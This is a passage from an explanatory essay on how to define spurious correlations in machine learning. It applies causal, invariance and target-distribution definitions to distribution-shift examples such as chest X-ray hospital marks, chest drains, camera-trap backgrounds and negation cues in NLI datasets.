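The simulation shows less about causes than its terminology suggests. If the equation describes how y comes about, then changing r changes y, so r is a cause of y and is not spurious under the causal definition. Its effect reverses, as that of the word "terrific" did over 150 years. The simulation shows that a system does better without a feature whose relation to the label has reversed. This holds whether or not the feature is a cause, and it already follows from the target-distribution definition.

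### How strong a shift has to be

The earlier example from *Invariant Risk Minimization* has a real effect, X₂, as well as a cause, X₁. The best rule in training predicts 0.09·X₁ + 0.91·X₂, and the causal rule predicts X₁. Suppose the new environment adds a disturbance, unrelated to the other variables, to X₂. The table includes a compromise, 0.55·X₁ + 0.45·X₂, which is the best rule when the disturbance has a variance of 11.

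| Variance of the disturbance | Error of the best training rule | Error of the compromise | Error of the causal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 11 | 10 | 5.5 | 10 |
| 100 | 83.6 | 23.8 | 10 |

The causal rule predicts better than the best training rule only when the disturbance has a variance above 11, eleven times the variance of X₂'s noise in training. Below that level, dropping X₂ because it is not a cause makes predictions worse. Far above it, the causal rule is much better than both of the other rules.

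Anchor regression, which Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues introduced in *Anchor regression* (2018), turns this trade-off into a method. An anchor is a variable that records where the data came from, such as the hospital, the year or the batch, and that none of the other variables influence. When the anchor is simply the environment, the method chooses the linear rule that minimises

(average squared error within environments) + γ × (average squared mean error of each environment).

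The first term uses each error minus the mean error of its environment. The second term is large if the rule systematically predicts too high in some environments and too low in others. With γ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary mean squared error, so the method is ordinary regression. With a larger γ, the method gives up some accuracy within environments to reduce the differences in mean error between them.

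The rule guards against shifts in the same directions as those that separate the training environments, and γ sets the size of those shifts. With γ = 4, for example, the rule guards against shifts twice as large as the observed ones. As γ grows without limit, the rule approaches the causal effects if the anchor influences the label only through the features and varies enough to identify those effects.

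Anchor regression therefore treats "use everything" and "use only causes" as two settings of one parameter, γ. The user still has to choose γ, and the training data can't determine the right value because they contain only past shifts. The method also can't protect against a kind of shift that is absent from the training data. If X₂ behaved identically in every training environment, no value of γ would reduce the weight on it.

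Nastl and Hardt ran similar simulations. They generated data from a causal graph with causes, effects, spurious features and hidden confounders, then shifted one part of the graph at a time by 0 to 10 standard deviations of the noise. They trained on 1,000 cases and tested on 1,000 shifted ones. Using all the features gave the best accuracy on the shifted data in every case but one. The exception was a strong shift in the anticausal features alone, where the causal features did better. These simulations favour the full feature set more than the simulation by Machlanski and colleagues does, partly because moving a feature's values is a milder shift than reversing its relation to the label.

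### Why using everything often works

Nastl and Hardt suggest an explanation for their result. If the environments are reweightings of one another, the most accurate predictor in one is also the most accurate in the others. This holds under covariate shift, where only the mix of people varies, but not under a label shift like the one between the hospital and the screening programme.

Liu and colleagues found that the probability of the label given the features often does change in tabular data, at least when accuracy falls a lot. But some change can be harmless, because the most accurate prediction depends only on which label is more likely. If the chance that a certain kind of person earns over $56,000 falls from 90% in one region to 60% in another, "yes" is still the best answer in both. The feature is then spurious on the invariance definition because its relation to the label is unstable,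 even though relying on it still gives the best answer. The change would matter to someone who needs accurate probabilities, such as a lender setting interest rates.

Nastl and Hardt's result covers only accuracy on tables of survey answers and medical records, with shifts between groups such as regions, schools and insurance types. They point to promising results for causal methods on photographs, including the camera-trap images of Beery and colleagues. But they also cite an earlier comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who found that no method designed for new environments, causal or otherwise, consistently beat ordinary training on image datasets.

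Nastl and Hardt also describe a case in which careful choice of features did help. Nestor and colleagues trained models on intensive-care records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. In 2008, the hospital changed its information system, and models that used the raw records became much less accurate. Models stayed surprisingly accurate when experts had first grouped different measurements of the same bodily quantity. Nastl and Hardt note that this supports causal modelling only if the grouped quantities are closer to the causes than the raw entries are. The grouping may also have helped by removing a difference in how the hospital recorded the same facts.

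### Later results

The comparison by Reddy and colleagues is partly a replication, and the causal set again did worst in new environments. But it uses the same lists of features, so any mistakes in how those features were sorted carry over. Most of the improvement came from the arguably causal features, so the result is stronger evidence for adding features beyond the strict causes than for using every feature.

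*Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) offers more independent evidence, from intensive care. Its system, cDEEP, uses an algorithm to look for the causes of a patient's outcome and then predicts from those variables alone. The developers trained it on patients aged 75 or under and tested it on older ones. In another test, they trained it on admissions before 2014 and tested it on later ones. They report high accuracy on the new patients. A version that also received the non-causal variables did even better, although the developers had a theorem that the causal version was the best in the worst case. They explain that non-causal variables may contain information that the causal ones miss. Both findings fit the arithmetic of X₁ and X₂, if an age gap or a few years is a mild shift.

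*CAFE* (2026) appears to favour causal information. It presents a system that uses an estimated causal graph to build new features from existing ones. On census data, the system was tested on three shifts: from California to Texas, from California to Ohio, and from 2014 to 2018. It kept 91.4% to 95.2% of the performance it had in familiar environments. In two of the three shifts, a rival system that built features from correlations alone did worse than a baseline that used only the original features. In artificial tests, CAFE's performance fell about a quarter to a third as much as that of its strongest correlation-based rivals, but those tests left the causal mechanism intact by design, which is the condition under which the theory predicts an advantage for causal features.

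CAFE is consistent with Nastl and Hardt because it never restricts a predictor to causes. It uses the causal graph as a loose guide to which combinations of features to try, and some errors in the graph need not ruin the result. The competing method's failures do show that adding features can make predictions worse. A feature constructed by searching for correlations with the label in Californian data may fit quirks of that data, whereas marital status and employer insurance are ordinary facts about a person, recorded for other reasons.

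## Can one correlation be spurious in one deployment and reliable in another?

Under the target-distribution definition, a correlation can be spurious in one deployment and reliable in another, because whether a feature is spurious depends on how it is used. "Grass is spurious" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the use. The non-causal features in Nastl and Hardt's experiment were useful for 16 particular targets, and their usefulness for any other target would need to be checked separately.

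### When following colour stops paying

Suppose that colour agrees with the label in 90% of ordinary cases and 10% of reversed ones, while shape agrees in 75% of both. If a share r of the cases in deployment are reversed, a system that follows colour has an accuracy of

0.9 × (1 − r) + 0.1 × r = 0.9 − 0.8r.

A system that follows shape is right 75% of the time, whatever the value of r. The two systems are equally accurate when 0.9 − 0.8r = 0.75, which gives r = 0.15/0.8 = 18.75%.

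| Share of reversed cases | Accuracy following colour | Accuracy following shape |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 75% |
| 10% | 82% | 75% |
| 18.75% | 75% | 75% |
| 30% | 66% | 75% |
| 100% | 10% | 75% |

The same colour feature in the same system is useful in any deployment where fewer than 18.75% of cases are reversed, and spurious in any where more are.

The break-even share of reversed cases, above which following shape is better than following colour, depends on how accurate shape is and how much harm each mistake does. If shape agreed with the label 85% of the time, that share would be 6.25%. In the original example, following colour instead of shape avoids 15 mistakes in every 100 ordinary cases and adds 65 in every 100 reversed ones. If a mistake on a reversed case does five times as much harm as one on an ordinary case, the break-even share is 4.4%.

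*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which concerns programs that choose the best algorithm for a given problem, also defines a spurious feature by the deployment distribution. It includes a proof that relying on such a feature raises the mean squared error in deployment by the average squared change the feature makes to the predictions. The proof assumes that, given the core features, the spurious feature is no longer related to the correct output in deployment. This condition is stricter than falling below the break-even point. With 30% of cases reversed, colour still agrees with the label 66% of the time, so it keeps some information about the label even though a system that follows colour does worse than one that follows shape.

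### One farm and the whole world

Suppose a farmer keeps cows on a pasture and camels in a sandy yard. On this farm, the background identifies the animal 98% of the time, while the animal's outline identifies it only 90% of the time because the camera is far away. The farmer should use the background. On a website that receives animal pictures from everywhere, the background might be right only 70% of the time, so relying on it would work poorly.

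Under the target-distribution definition, the background is spurious for the website but not for the farm. Under the invariance definition, it is not spurious if the stated set of environments contains only this farm in different months and the relation holds in all of them, but it is spurious if the set includes other countries. Under the causal definition, it is spurious for both uses, because moving a cow into the yard does not change what animal it is.

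Real camera-trap videos show a similar dependence on place. *The PanAf-FGBG Dataset* (Brookes, Kukushkin and colleagues, 2025) pairs videos of wild chimpanzees from 389 camera locations with videos from the same cameras without a chimpanzee. The task was to recognise the chimpanzee's behaviour. The table gives one type of network's mean average precision, a score out of 100 for how well the network ranks the videos for each behaviour. All the test videos contained a chimpanzee.

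| What the network learned from | Score at familiar cameras | Score at new cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Only how common each behaviour is | 14.7 | 14.9 |
| Videos without a chimpanzee | 30.0 | 18.3 |
| Videos with a chimpanzee | 41.3 | 18.1 |
| Both kinds of video | 45.0 | 18.8 |

A network that never saw a chimpanzee in training scored twice as high as guessing at familiar cameras, but only slightly higher than guessing at new ones. Adding the empty videos, which show no chimpanzee, raised scores by 3.7 points at familiar cameras and 0.8 at new ones. The small gains at new cameras do not settle whether scenery helps or hurts there, because the videos with a chimpanzee show scenery too. Brookes and colleagues provide a better test by cancelling out the background information inside the networks. This raised scores at new cameras by 5.42% for one type of network and 3.75% for another, which suggests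 that reliance on scenery had been lowering them.

The causal role of scenery is less simple for chimpanzees than for cows. Chimpanzees climb trees and feed at termite mounds, so parts of the scenery help to cause their behaviour. Removing a mound would change what the animals do there, but erasing it from the video would not. Scenery can also indicate which animal is present. *Animal Identification with Independent Foreground and Background Modeling* (2024) notes that backgrounds help to recognise individual animals that keep to a few places.

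Ecologists are often in the farmer's position. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers focus on making systems work at new sites, while users mostly want a system to stay accurate at one site. But the distribution at a single site also changes with the seasons, plants and animal populations. Training a wildlife model further on a site's past images lowered its average accuracy on the next period's images from 75.8% to 53.2% across 20 camera traps. A more careful training recipe raised it to 82.2%. The researchers attribute the drop to changes at the sites and to the small, unbalanced sets of images, so it doesn't measure the effect of the background alone.

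### Hospital marks on chest X-rays

The pneumonia detector that learned to use a metal token shows the same problem in medicine. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a hospital network in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

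A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the lungs, would have scored 0.861. The network scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. Marks that identify the hospital help to rank patients from different hospitals, but not two patients from the same one. These marks were easy to detect, since a second network trained to name the hospital was right about 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images.

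The first network's score fell from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana. This drop does not establish that the marks hurt its performance, since networks trained on only one of the two hospitals scored lower still in Indiana (0.756 and 0.725). Zech and colleagues therefore ran a more controlled experiment with five training sets. Each had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and the sets differed only in how unequally the cases were divided between the hospitals.

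| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC on the same two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the network did at the two hospitals. All four networks trained with an unequal division of cases between the hospitals did worse in Indiana than the one trained with an equal division. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so each figure from there could be off by almost 0.1, but the pattern is what one would expect if the networks relied on the marks.

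Under the target-distribution definition, the marks are not spurious for ranking a mixed queue from the same two hospitals, because they are useful there, but they probably are spurious for Indiana. Under the causal definition, they are spurious in both cases, because changing the marks does not change whether a patient has pneumonia.

The invariance definition is hard to apply if the environments are the hospitals, because a mark that identifies one hospital hardly ever occurs in another. If the environments are the five training sets, however, the marks are spurious, because 5% of cases with the Mount Sinai mark have pneumonia in one set and 9.9% do in another.

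The problem persists even when the system is restricted to one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could always tell emergency X-rays from ward X-rays. The two departments had scanners from different manufacturers, and 32.8% of emergency patients had pneumonia, compared with 41.1% of ward patients.

### Chest drains

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung caused by air between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a network trained on the NIH images. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the cases it missed had no drain, and then labelled which test images showed one.

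Of the pneumothorax cases in the test set, 80% had a drain. The network's AUROC was 0.94 on cases with a drain, 0.77 on cases without one, and 0.87 overall. Among the images it flagged, 90% of those with drains and 60% of those without had a pneumothorax. If all three AUROCs used the same healthy images, the overall one should be about 0.91 rather than 0.87, so the exact gap in performance between cases with and without drains is uncertain, but it is large.

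Suppose a hospital archive has 1,000 images, 50 of them with a pneumothorax. Forty of these 50 show a chest drain, as do 10 of the other 950. Flagging every image with a drain finds 40 of the 50 cases, which might satisfy a researcher sorting old records. Among 1,000 new emergency patients with the same rate of pneumothorax, nobody has a drain yet, so the same rule finds none of the 50 cases. These patients most need a diagnosis, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless.

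The drain is therefore not spurious for sorting the archive, but it probably is for the emergency department. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did not train a comparison system that cannot use drains. If such a system scored above 0.77 on untreated patients, the drain would clearly be spurious in the emergency department.

Under the invariance definition, whether the drain is spurious depends on which environments are in the stated set. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that, in both the NIH images and CheXpert, another large public collection, classifiers were more confident of a pneumothorax when a drain was visible. This suggests that the link holds in the archives of different hospitals. In the example, however, an image without a drain has a 1.1% chance of showing a pneumothorax in the archive (10 of 950) and a 5% chance in the emergency department, so the drain is spurious if the set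 includes both.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the drain a non-causal feature. This is true of the drain's appearance in the image, since erasing the tube from the image would not change the diagnosis. The physical drain does affect the lung, but in the opposite direction to the correlation, as in the tutoring example.

| Feature | Use | Causal | Invariance | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | One farm | spurious | not spurious across the farm's months | not spurious |
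| Background | Pictures from everywhere | spurious | spurious across countries | spurious |
| Hospital mark | Mixed queue from the same two hospitals | spurious | spurious across the five training sets | not spurious |
| Hospital mark | Indiana | spurious | spurious across the five training sets | probably spurious |
| Picture of a drain | Sorting old records | spurious | probably not spurious across archives | not spurious |
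| Picture of a drain | Finding untreated patients | spurious | spurious if the set includes new arrivals | probably spurious |

Zech and colleagues had foreseen the problem with drains, warning that a system relying on common medical practice may generalise well to other hospitals and still be of little use in the clinic. The problem still affects evaluation. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), which tests systems that interpret both images and text, repeats its main experiment on a second dataset partly because the positive cases in the NIH images include patients whom doctors had already treated.

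### Correlations of the world and of the dataset

Whether a correlation holds in a new deployment depends partly on its origin. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) distinguishes two origins. A world-induced correlation exists before anyone collects data. For example, waterbirds appear over water more often than landbirds do. A sampling-induced correlation comes from how someone collected the data. In their example, a photographer's signature appears on the waterbird pictures in a dataset but on none of the landbird pictures.

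The first kind of correlation will usually hold in new cases from the same world. The second holds only if new cases go through the same collection process, which they seldom do. Both rules have exceptions. The signature would still be a good cue for sorting more pictures from the same source, and water would be a poor cue in a museum of stuffed birds.

Steinmann and colleagues count both kinds as spurious if the feature is not relevant to solving the task as intended. If the task were to sort pictures by habitat, water would be relevant and the bird's own features would be spurious. Whether a feature is spurious under their definition therefore depends on what the people who set the task wanted, and even a correlation that never failed could be spurious.

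The X-ray cases mix the two origins. Hospital marks predicted pneumonia because Zech and colleagues combined images from two hospitals, so in that sense the dataset created the correlation. But part of the difference between the hospitals was real, since most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Another part came from labelling, because the program that processed the Mount Sinai reports counted a case as positive even if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. A mark that identifies Mount Sinai is therefore evidence of sicker patients, but also of looser labelling, which doesn't help a doctor.

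### Relearning what an unstable feature means

With labelled cases from a new environment, a system can relearn what colour indicates there instead of trusting it as before or ignoring it. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) added an artificial feature to medical records that disagreed with the label 90% of the time at the test site. Their stated goal was a system that ignores this feature. But they also trained a system on the test site itself and treated its performance as an informal upper limit for the others. That system would learn to use the feature, because reversing it gives the correct label 90% of the time.

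Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, found a way to do this without labels from the new environment. In Colored MNIST, their method works roughly as follows:

1. Learn from the training environments how shape, the stable feature, predicts the label.
2. Guess the label of each unlabelled image in the new environment from its shape.
3. Count how often each guess goes with each colour, and correct for the known error rate of the guesses.
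4. Combine what colour now means with the prediction from shape.

Suppose colour agrees with the label 10% of the time in the new environment, so 10% of the red images have label 1. The guess from shape is 1 for 75% of the images with label 1 and 25% of those with label 0, so it is 1 for 30% of the red images. The system observes only the 30%, but it can calculate the share of red images with label 1 from it: (30 − 25)/(75 − 25) = 10%. The same arithmetic recovered the prevalence of a disease from the share of people a system flags. Since 90% of the red images have label 0, the system can now use colour to reach 90% accuracy, even though its guesses from shape were right only 75% of the time.

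In the experiment, ordinary training scored 27.9% in the test environment and invariant risk minimization scored 69.7%. The new method scored 88.1%, close to the 89.9% scored by a network trained on labelled images from the test environment.

Eastwood and colleagues prove that, with enough unlabelled data, the method finds the best possible use of colour under three conditions. Shape must have the same relation to the label as in training. Shape must also carry some information about the label in the new environment, because the calculation above would divide by zero if guesses from shape were no better than chance. Finally, shape and colour must be independent among images with the same label.

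A version of one of their counterexamples shows why the last condition matters. Suppose shape and colour are unrelated. In one world, only red digits from 5 to 9 have label 1, and in another, only green digits from 5 to 9 do. Shape predicts the label equally well in both worlds, but colour has opposite meanings. The unlabelled images look identical in both, so no method could use them to determine which world they came from.

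The method can fail just as badly when the first condition doesn't hold. If colour agreed with the label 90% of the time and shape only 25%, the unlabelled images would again look the same as in the worked example, so the method would predict the opposite of the label that colour indicates and be right 10% of the time.

The conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary. On artificial data that broke the independence condition, the method still scored 88.6%, compared with 74.9% without adapting. On a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, adapting raised accuracy by two to three points for each style. On a set of medical images, all the methods compared did about equally well.

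Adaptation would not make a drain detector useful in the emergency department. None of the new arrivals has a drain, so the best a system can learn there is to ignore the absence of one.

### When the target is unknown or there are many

The target-distribution definition assumes that the target is known, but often it isn't. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) presents a method that uses no data from the target, because the relations between labels and irrelevant features can change over time or from place to place. A company that sells one system to a hundred hospitals has a hundred targets. Zhang and colleagues therefore define the goal as minimizing the worst-case error over all possible environments.

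Having many targets is not a serious difficulty, because an evaluator can apply the definition to each one. The evaluator also doesn't need to know each target exactly. In the colour example, it is enough to know whether the share of reversed cases is above or below 18.75%.

Choosing between colour and shape is difficult when the plausible range of reversal rates includes the break-even point. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 90% chance that 5% of cases will be reversed and a 10% chance that 60% will be. Following colour would be right 86% of the time in the first case and 42% in the second, or 81.6% on average. That beats the 75% from following shape, but a hospital that could not tolerate 42% should still prefer shape. The definition does not settle this choice. Someone who cares only about the worst case will prefer stable features, for the reason given by the worst-case theorem.

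### If every possible distribution counts

Bell and Wang point out that an evaluator who avoids choosing a target distribution by requiring a correlation to hold everywhere would have to call every correlation spurious, because each one fails in some possible distribution. They compare this to the "no free lunch" theorems, under which, roughly, no method is better than another when averaged over all possible problems. The word "spurious" would apply to the cow as well as the grass, and even to the shape of a digit, whose correlation with the label fails once someone reverses most of the labels.

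This objection defeats the invariance definition only if the set of environments is unspecified. The target-distribution definition avoids it by naming a single distribution, but its classification of a feature covers only that distribution.

*Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) considers the set of all collections of pictures with cows and camels on beaches or grass in any proportion. The background is spurious relative to this set because the proportions vary. But defining the set this way already assumes that the scenery may change and the look of a cow may not. If the set contained only pictures from one farm, the background could be reliable.

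Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023), in *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, offer a more general limit by counting only "natural" shifts, meaning those found in data that people collect without interfering. For example, they would count a stop sign with chipped edges but not a green one. This excludes far-fetched cases, but Bell and Wang observe that a natural shift may mean pictures from another city to one researcher and pictures from another continent to a second.

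The distance between two deployments doesn't reliably predict whether a correlation will hold in both, either. The link between drains and pneumothorax appears in two separate collections of X-rays, but it would disappear if a model moved from the ward to the emergency department of one hospital. A stated set of environments is informative about drains only if it includes patients before and after treatment, however many hospitals it covers.

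## Are correlations between single words and labels in language benchmarks spurious?

The link between a word and a label can reverse from one sentence to the next. "Amazing" is praise in "the film was amazing" but not in "the film was far from amazing". From examples like this, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Competency Problems* that every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious in any language understanding task.

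### The case against every single word

Speakers build meaning by combining words, and negation, sarcasm or metaphor can reverse what any one word suggests. Someone who understands English would not judge a review by the presence of "amazing" alone, so a test of understanding should not reward a system for doing so. Gardner and colleagues call a task a competency problem if no single feature carries information about the label. With two labels, this means

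P(Y = 1 | word) = 0.5 for every word.

Real datasets rarely meet this condition, and Gardner and colleagues use a simple model to explain why. Suppose a writer draws reviews at random from a supply that does meet it. Whenever a review contains "amazing" and is negative, the writer discards it with probability r and draws another. A review with "amazing" in the finished dataset is then positive with probability 1/(2 − r), which is 50% if r is 0 and 67% if r is 0.5. Collecting more reviews this way would make smaller biases easier to detect, but it would not bring the 67% back to 50%.

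Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is useful if the only aim is to sort film reviews, but they object to using it when the aim is a machine that understands how people express sentiment. Their claim is therefore close to a target-distribution definition with one fixed target, much like the "ideal" distribution of Zhou, Ma and colleagues. That target is a set of texts in which each word is equally common with every label, whether or not anyone writes such texts.

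### A toy grammar for restaurant reviews

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, tested the claim on an artificial grammar small enough to work out by hand. Each review consists of a dish, a linking verb that may be negated, and an adjective, as in "The pizza wasn't disappointing." The verb and adjective together determine whether the review is positive, and the dish has no effect.

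The grammar first chooses a dish and a sentiment together. A number α between −1 and 1 controls how strongly the two are linked.

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | (1 + α)/4 | (1 − α)/4 |
| Sushi | (1 − α)/4 | (1 + α)/4 |

If α is 0.6, 40% of all reviews praise pizza and 10% criticise it, so 80% of pizza reviews are positive. This correlation exists only because these reviewers like pizza. Changing "pizza" to "sushi" in "the pizza was delicious" leaves the review positive. Eisenstein calls this counterfactual invariance, meaning that the label does not change when the feature does.

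The grammar then chooses words to express the sentiment. A positive review contains "was delicious" with probability β₊, and otherwise "wasn't disappointing". A negative review contains "was disappointing" with probability β₋, and otherwise "wasn't delicious". With β₊ = 0.9 and β₋ = 0.1, 100 positive and 100 negative reviews would look like this:

| | was delicious | wasn't disappointing | was disappointing | wasn't delicious |
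|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative reviews | 0 | 0 | 10 | 90 |

"Delicious" appears in 90 positive reviews and 90 negative ones, so by itself it carries no information about the label. But swapping the adjective in any of the 200 reviews would reverse that review's label. The verb alone predicts the label correctly 90% of the time.

The formula given earlier for the causal definition, P(Y | do(X = x)), wrongly makes the adjective spurious in this example. If someone changed every adjective to "delicious", 100 of the 200 reviews would be positive. If someone changed them all to "disappointing", 100 would again be positive, though a different 100. The formula compares averages, in which these reversals cancel out. In language, one has to apply the causal definition to one sentence at a time.

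The statistical association between a word and a label depends on how often writers combine that word with other words and with each label. The word's causal relevance depends on what the label of a given sentence would be if that word were different and the rest stayed the same. In the grammar, α, β₊ and β₋ only set frequencies, so they can create an association when the word has no effect on the label, and they can remove the association when the word affects the label in every sentence.

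Every word in this grammar is uninformative only if α = 0 and β₊ = β₋ = 0.5, which would require reviewers to negate half of their verbs. A larger grammar has more such conditions, and Eisenstein expects real text to meet all of them very rarely. Even in text that met them all, changing a verb or an adjective would still reverse the label.

### Verdicts on "pizza", "amazing" and "not"

On the causal definition, "pizza" is spurious in this task. It is also spurious on the invariance definition if the stated set includes a town where people prefer sushi. On the target-distribution definition, the answer depends on what else the system can read. A system that understands the verb and the adjective doesn't need the dish, so the dish cannot lower its accuracy. But if a system ignores the verb, and the adjective alone agrees with the label 70% of the time, then with α at 0.6 it does best in training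 by following the dish, which is right 80% of the time. In a town where α is −0.6, following the dish would be right 20% of the time and following the adjective 70%, so "pizza" is spurious for that system in that town.

The word "amazing" in a review is not spurious on the causal definition, because replacing it with "dull" would usually change the sentiment label. On the invariance definition, it can be spurious if people negate it or use it sarcastically more often in some environments than in others. For example, if 95% of its uses on a film site and 70% of its uses on a more sarcastic forum are in positive reviews, it is spurious relative to those two environments. It would still help a simple system predict labels on both sites, so it is not spurious on the target-distribution definition if either site is the target. It would be spurious if the target were a test made up of negated sentences,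 or any other data where context usually reverses the word's meaning.

Eisenstein argues that correlations with a causal basis do damage only under more extreme shifts, in which the meanings of words change. Such changes do happen, as the history of "terrific" shows. But in his own grammar, a single word can also fail as a predictor under a milder shift. If β₊ and β₋ both fell from 0.9 to 0.3, the accuracy of a rule that used only the adjective would fall from 90% to 30%, although every word had kept its meaning. Only the verb and the adjective together have a stable relation to the label.

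"Not" is also causally relevant, since adding or removing it can reverse a review's sentiment. Its correlation with the label depends even more on writers' habits, because the word is neither favourable nor unfavourable by itself.

| Word | Causal | Invariance | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pizza" | spurious | spurious if tastes differ between environments | spurious where tastes are reversed, for a system that reads the rest poorly |
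| "amazing" | not spurious | spurious if negation or sarcasm is more common in some environments | spurious where context reverses most uses |
| "not" | not spurious | spurious if writers use negation differently | spurious where those habits are reversed, for a system that follows "not" alone |

Gardner and colleagues would call all three words spurious. Eisenstein recommends that people who clean datasets focus on words like "pizza", which are correlated with the label but have no effect on it.

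### Negation as a sign of contradiction

The best-known example of a single word that predicts the label comes from natural language inference. In this task, a system decides whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For SNLI, a large dataset for the task, paid workers read a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false.

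Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises they are meant to be compared with. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test pairs correctly, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied text, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, against 35.4% and 35.2% for always choosing the most common label.

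Words such as "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs of contradiction. For example, given a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks". *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) suggests that negating the caption is the easiest way to write something false. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) examined a part of SNLI in which 592 hypotheses contained "Nobody", and 93% of these were contradictions.

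Systems trained on the data learned to associate single words with labels. Gardner and colleagues took a network trained on SNLI and gave it one-word inputs. On average, the probability it assigned to a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the 50 words most strongly associated with that label than for the 50 least associated with it. One-word inputs are very unnatural, as they acknowledge, so the effect in real sentences may differ.

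Negation was an important reason researchers became interested in spurious correlations in language, but Eisenstein points out that it has no special status under either his causal criterion or the requirement that words be uninformative. In his grammar, changing either "wasn't" or "delicious" reverses the label. A dataset's makers could set β₊ equal to β₋, which makes the verb uninformative, or set β₊ to 1 − β₋, which makes the adjective uninformative. Neither criterion gives them a reason to prefer the first option to the second.

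Singling out negation therefore requires a further principle. Eisenstein tentatively suggests that each word should be directly informative about only a few kinds of label. "Delicious" would then be a proper cue for sentiment, but "not" occurs in texts of every kind and should not be a cue for every kind of label.

Another reason is that the correlation comes from people inventing false sentences quickly, and other writers have different habits. In *IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian dataset, the three words most typical of contradiction were all negations when lay people wrote the hypotheses, but only one was a negation when experts wrote them. Proebsting and Poliak gave SNLI's instructions to language models. In Mistral 7B's sentences, 94% of the 8,068 uses of "not" were in contradictions. In GPT-4's sentences, none of the ten most frequent words that strongly indicated contradiction was a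 negation. The most frequent was "swimming", because GPT-4 often contradicted a caption by putting people in a pool.

"Not" is therefore spurious on the invariance definition if the environments are groups of writers. It helps predict the labels of further SNLI pairs but is likely to mislead on pairs by other authors. It isn't spurious on the causal definition for someone who reads the finished pair, since deleting "not" from the sentence about the bamboo sticks would change the correct answer. But the workers received the label first and wrote a sentence to fit it. If the label is what the worker intended, every word in the hypothesis is an effect of it, and the same difficulty arises as with the handwritten 7.

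### What balancing a dataset can achieve

One remedy is to balance the data by adding or removing examples until no word predicts the label. Gururangan and colleagues warn that careless removal creates new cues. For example, deleting every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word only in entailments and neutral pairs, so it becomes a sign that a pair is not a contradiction.

In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) find that language researchers use "spurious" in three ways: for a correlation that exists for no apparent reason, for one that does not carry over to new contexts, and, as Gardner and colleagues do, for any correlation between a word and a label. Eisenstein condenses their discussion into two senses, non-causal and non-robust, and argues that the two tend to coincide because frequencies vary between kinds of text more than the rules of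 a language do. That is a reasonable expectation for language, but Nastl and Hardt's useful non-causal features indicate that it does not hold in general.

To see how balancing can do too little, suppose a training set contains four phrases:

- "very good" (positive)
- "very bad" (negative)
- "not good" (negative)
- "not bad" (positive)

Each of the four words appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A system can still memorise that the pair "very good" is positive, and then get "not very good" wrong. Removing that cue would require balancing pairs of words as well.

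But balancing pairs can remove what the system is supposed to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky give the example of a task with two inputs, each 0 or 1, where the label is 1 if the inputs differ. Neither input alone predicts the label. Balancing the pairs would require adding each pair again with the opposite label, which would leave nothing to learn. Balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest document has the same effect on any text dataset. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would remove the misleading correlations and keep the useful ones.

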